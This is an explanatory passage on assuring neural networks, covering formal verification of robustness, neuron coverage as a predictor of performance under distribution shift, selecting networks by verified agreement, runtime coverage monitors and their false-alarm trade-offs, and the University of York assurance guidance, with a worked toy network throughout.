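It helps to have a proof that the network doesn't fail on any input within the adversary's reach. Grese and Pasareanu describe how verification tools can provide one in *Verification of the learned model*, part of the University of York's assurance guidance. For a given input x, a tool proves that the network's answer is the same for every input within a distance δ of x, or finds the smallest change that alters the answer. A tool can also rule out a particularly serious mistake. For example, if a network classifies a driver's reaction time as slow, medium or fast, the proof might show that no small change makes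 it label a fast driver as slow.

In the example network, an adversary who starts from (0.9, 0.9) and can change each coordinate by at most 0.05 cannot cause a failure. The highest output the adversary can reach is exactly 0.9, at (0.95, 0.95). If the limit is any larger than 0.05, the adversary can cause a failure.

Such a proof covers only the area around one input. Grese and Pasareanu describe a method that covers more of the input space by grouping data points with the same label and then verifying the largest possible region around the centre of each group. This guarantees that the network gives the same answer throughout the region, but whether that answer is correct still depends on the labels.

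### Can a network's interior predict how it copes with a shift?

A network's ordinary accuracy can be a poor predictor of how well it performs in a new environment. The three steering networks of Byun and colleagues are an example, and the table gives their mean errors.

| Network | Validation images | Test images from another environment |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | 0.0102 | 0.0959 |
| LeNet | 0.0272 | 0.0610 |
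| Network-in-Network | 0.0614 | 0.0504 |

The ranking reversed in the new environment, so a developer who chose the network with the lowest validation error would have picked the worst one.

In *Neuron Activation Coverage*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) look for a better predictor inside the network. They measure which neuron values the training data cover, instead of the test data. A value counts as covered if it occurred often in training, and they assume that a network is more likely to make mistakes at values that were rare in training.

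They describe each neuron by a state between 0 and 1. It combines the neuron's output with a gradient that reflects how much the neuron influences the network's answer and how confident that answer is. With c for the density at which a state counts as fully covered,

coverage of a state = min(density of the training data at that state / c, 1)

Averaging this over all neurons for one input gives a score for how familiar the input is. Averaging it over all possible states gives a score for the whole network.

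A simplified version for the example network uses the neurons' outputs directly and divides each range into ten sections. Suppose the training data fill the square evenly, and a section is fully covered when it holds at least 1% of them. The top section of h1 holds 0.5%, so it is half covered. The failing input (1, 1) has h1 in that section and h2 in a fully covered one, so its score is 0.75. The input (1, 0.05) also scores 0.75, because its h2 is in the top section, but the network passes there with y = −0.9. The score identifies rare neuron values, only some of which lead to failures.

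Liu and colleagues first tested whether the input score can separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, which came from other datasets. They set the cut-off so that the method accepted 95% of the familiar images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the method also accepted 18.3% of the unfamiliar images, compared with 24.3% for the best earlier method. For CIFAR-100, it accepted 40.1%, compared with 50.7%.

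The averages combine very different results across datasets. The CIFAR-100 network accepted 22.0% of handwritten digits but 73.6% of the images in Places365, a collection of scenes. One older method accepted only 53.6% of the Places365 images. The results also depend on the method's settings. In one test on CIFAR-10, changing the steepness of the function that produces the states from 100 to 1,000 raised the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 23.5% to 92.7%.

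### Choosing a network for a new environment

Liu and colleagues then used the network score to choose between versions of a network saved during training. Their four datasets each show the same kinds of object in several settings or styles, such as photographs and sketches. They trained on all but one setting and tested on the one left out. The table compares their score with validation accuracy, averaged over the datasets. The rank correlation measures how well each predicted the saved versions' ranking by performance in the unseen setting, with 100 being a perfect match.

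| Network | Rank correlation, validation accuracy | Rank correlation, network score | Accuracy of choice by validation | Accuracy of choice by network score | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 56.5 | 62.5 | 61.77% | 62.47% | 64.72% |
| ResNet-50 | 48.7 | 50.0 | 68.34% | 68.51% | 70.65% |
| ViT-t16 | 62.2 | 65.7 | 61.19% | 61.73% | 63.46% |
| ViT-b16 | 29.9 | 41.5 | 73.03% | 74.10% | 76.16% |

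The network score was the better predictor for all four networks, but choosing by it raised accuracy by only 0.17 to 1.07 percentage points, or 7% to 34% of the gain from a perfect choice. For ResNet-50 on one of the datasets, it lowered accuracy by 1.29 points. Liu and colleagues suspect the correlations are modest partly because the datasets contain so few settings. On a collection of 323 settings, the correlation rose as they used more of the test data.

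These results are some evidence that neuron values contain information about shift. They do not show that a test suite with high neuron coverage predicts good behaviour in a new environment, because the score measures the training data and uses no test suite. Guo and colleagues still list the correlation between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open challenge.

If testers can already collect inputs from the new environment, a simpler option is to choose among them by how uncertain the network is about each one. Byun and colleagues did this with driving images, measuring uncertainty by running the network repeatedly with some neurons randomly switched off and comparing the answers. The network failed on between 55.7% and 78.3% of the chosen images, compared with about a sixth of randomly chosen ones. Choosing by uncertainty found a higher share of failures than any coverage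 criterion did, and combining it with a coverage criterion lowered the share. Most criteria based on the network's interior were not consistently better than random choice.

### Selecting networks that agree everywhere

Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, use formal verification to choose between networks. They train several networks for the same task, changing only the random seed. Their hypothesis is that good solutions resemble each other while bad ones each go wrong in their own way, so networks that agree on unfamiliar inputs are probably right. The method has three steps:

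1. **Define the new domain.** The user states a range for every input, including values that did not occur in training.
2. **Measure disagreement.** For each pair of networks, a verifier finds the largest difference between their outputs anywhere in the domain. It does this by repeatedly asking whether the difference can exceed a certain value and narrowing the range.
3. **Remove outliers.** Each network's score is its average disagreement with the others. The method removes the quarter with the highest scores, recalculates and repeats.

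Suppose network A is the example network, B is again the copy with 1.2 instead of 1 inside h1, and C is a copy without h2, so that y = h1. Over the unit square, A and B differ by at most 0.2, while C differs from each of them by up to 1. The scores are 0.6 for A, 0.6 for B and 1 for C, so the method removes C. This is sensible, because C fails on 0.5% of inputs, more than either of the others. But A and B have equal scores, although A fails near (1, 1) and B never fails. Agreement to within 0.2 therefore does not show that either network meets the requirement.

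Amir and colleagues first tried the method on Cartpole, a standard task in which a network moves a cart to balance a pole. They trained 16 networks on a short platform and defined a domain with a platform about four times as long. All 16 did well on the short platform, but 11 did poorly in a simulation on the longer one. The method kept three networks, all from the five that did well on both. A random pick of three networks would have included only good ones less than 2% of the time.

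The other main test used Aurora, a network that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. The initial sending rate was at most 1.5 times the connection's capacity in training, but it could be up to 8 times that capacity in the new domain. Seven of the 16 networks handled the new conditions. The method removed all 9 that did not, starting with the four worst, and the network it selected was the best of the 16. When Amir and colleagues replaced the verifier with a gradient search, the search often missed the largest disagreements, and in most cases the method selected networks that generalised poorly.

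The disagreement scores have an advantage over a failure probability because they do not depend on an input distribution. The verifier considers every input in the domain. In further Aurora tests with other distributions over the same domain, the networks that the method had removed again did poorly. But the proof covers only the disagreement, and only experiments link agreement to good performance. Networks can also agree because they share a mistake, and the user still has to anticipate the new domain. Cartpole has 4 inputs and Aurora has 30, far fewer than a photograph. A later version, *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024), reports success on further supervised and unsupervised learning tasks.

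### Coverage as a warning during operation

A monitor can check each input as it arrives, even if nobody can anticipate every shift. Rossolini, Biondi and Buttazzo (2021), in *Increasing the Confidence of Deep Neural Networks by Coverage Analysis*, run a classifier on training examples that it classifies correctly and with high confidence, and record the neuron values that occur for each class. The monitor then compares a new input's neuron values with the record for the predicted class and rejects the prediction if too few match.

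They tested four ways to make the comparison on handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing images (Fashion-MNIST). The table shows SRC, the simplest, and kNNC, which looks up the trusted inputs with the most similar neuron values.

| | SRC, digits | kNNC, digits | SRC, clothing | kNNC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W attack, detected | 97.1% | 96.0% | 81.3% | 90.7% |
| stronger version of the PGD attack, detected | 100% | 95.5% | 97.9% | 85.9% |
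| artificial images unlike the training data, detected | 100% | 34.6% | 100% | 84.2% |
| false alarms on trusted test images | 0.9% | 4.5% | 11.0% | 7.9% |

SRC increased the network's running time by 22.9% and needed just over a megabyte of memory. kNNC increased the running time by 1,188%, and its record took up more than 3 gigabytes.

Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem when unsafe inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unsafe and the monitor detects every one. If it also flags 0.9% of safe inputs, about 10% of its alarms are genuine. If it flags 11%, fewer than 1% are genuine, and operators may start to ignore the alarms.

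The attack detection rates are also somewhat favourable, because Rossolini and colleagues set the monitor's thresholds using examples of the same attacks. They then designed an attack that also tries to keep every neuron within its recorded range. On digits, SRC's detection rate fell from 98.4% without this extra aim to 74.9% with it. Adding some of the new adversarial examples to the calibration data raised the rate to 92.5%, but an attacker could adapt to the new thresholds too.

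A monitor that checks each neuron's range separately can also accept unfamiliar inputs. In the example network, h1 and h2 each range from 0 to 1, but their sum never exceeds 1 for inputs in the square. The input (1.4, 0.5) lies outside the square and gives h1 = h2 = 0.9. The monitor accepts it because each value is within its range, although the combination never occurred in training. Dividing the values into smaller boxes would reveal the new combination. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) builds monitors from such boxes and proposes a measure, clustering coverage, to help choose how finely to group the data.

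### Detecting a shift from many inputs

Berthier and colleagues propose two ways to use their Bayesian network, which stores how often each range of a hidden feature occurs, as a monitor. The first flags an input as an outlier if the Bayesian network gives it a probability of zero. Training inputs never get a probability of zero, so they cause no false alarms, but a new, harmless input still can. The second rebuilds the probability tables from inputs collected in use and compares them with the original tables, which can reveal a shift that no single input would.

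The example network shows why both checks are useful. The features here are the sums inside h1 and h2, each split at zero. The failing input (1, 1) turns on h1 only, as do a quarter of all inputs, so the outlier check does not flag it. But if the inputs move to the corner [0.9, 1] × [0.9, 1], h1 is on every time instead of half the time. Under the old distribution, ten inputs in a row that turn on h1 would have a probability of 1 in 1,024, so the comparison of tables can detect the shift quickly.

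An alarm rate can serve the same purpose. Suppose a monitor warns whenever h1 or h2 exceeds 0.9. It warns on 1% of inputs under the original distribution and on 50% in the corner. It catches every failure in both cases, but only because this network happens to fail at rare neuron values. If the network also failed on a small patch around (0.2, 0.5), the monitor would miss those failures, because both neurons are off there, as they are for a quarter of all inputs.

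Grese and Pasareanu suggest using verified regions as guards, which avoids this weakness. The system relies on the network only when an input falls in a region where the network's behaviour has been proved. In the example network, y can exceed 0.9 only if h1 does, so a guard could reject every input for which h1 exceeds 0.9. It would reject 0.5% of inputs under the original distribution and 50% in the corner. No accepted input could violate the requirement, whatever the distribution, even if an adversary chose the input. A shift would then raise the rejection rate instead of the failure rate, so the system needs a safe way to carry on without the network.

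### What assurance guidance means by coverage

The main text of the University of York's guidance, *Verification of the learned model*, says developers should demonstrate that a learned model satisfies its safety requirements throughout operation. This requires evidence about all the defined operating scenarios in the defined operating environment. Developers can obtain it by analysing the model without running it, or by testing the model in the finished system, in a simulator or in both.

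The guidance uses "coverage" to mean whether the test data are sufficient, and it requires those data to be separate from the data used for learning. This is coverage of situations when read together with the demand for evidence on every scenario. The guidance does not mention neuron coverage, so a developer who wanted to rely on a neuron coverage figure would have to explain how it supports a claim about a particular scenario. That is difficult because neuron coverage is only weakly linked to faults.

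The word "defined" matters because developers need no evidence for a scenario that nobody listed. The guidance acknowledges that all verification approaches have a related problem, because developers have to make assumptions about the environment to build a usable model of it, and these assumptions are hard to specify and verify.
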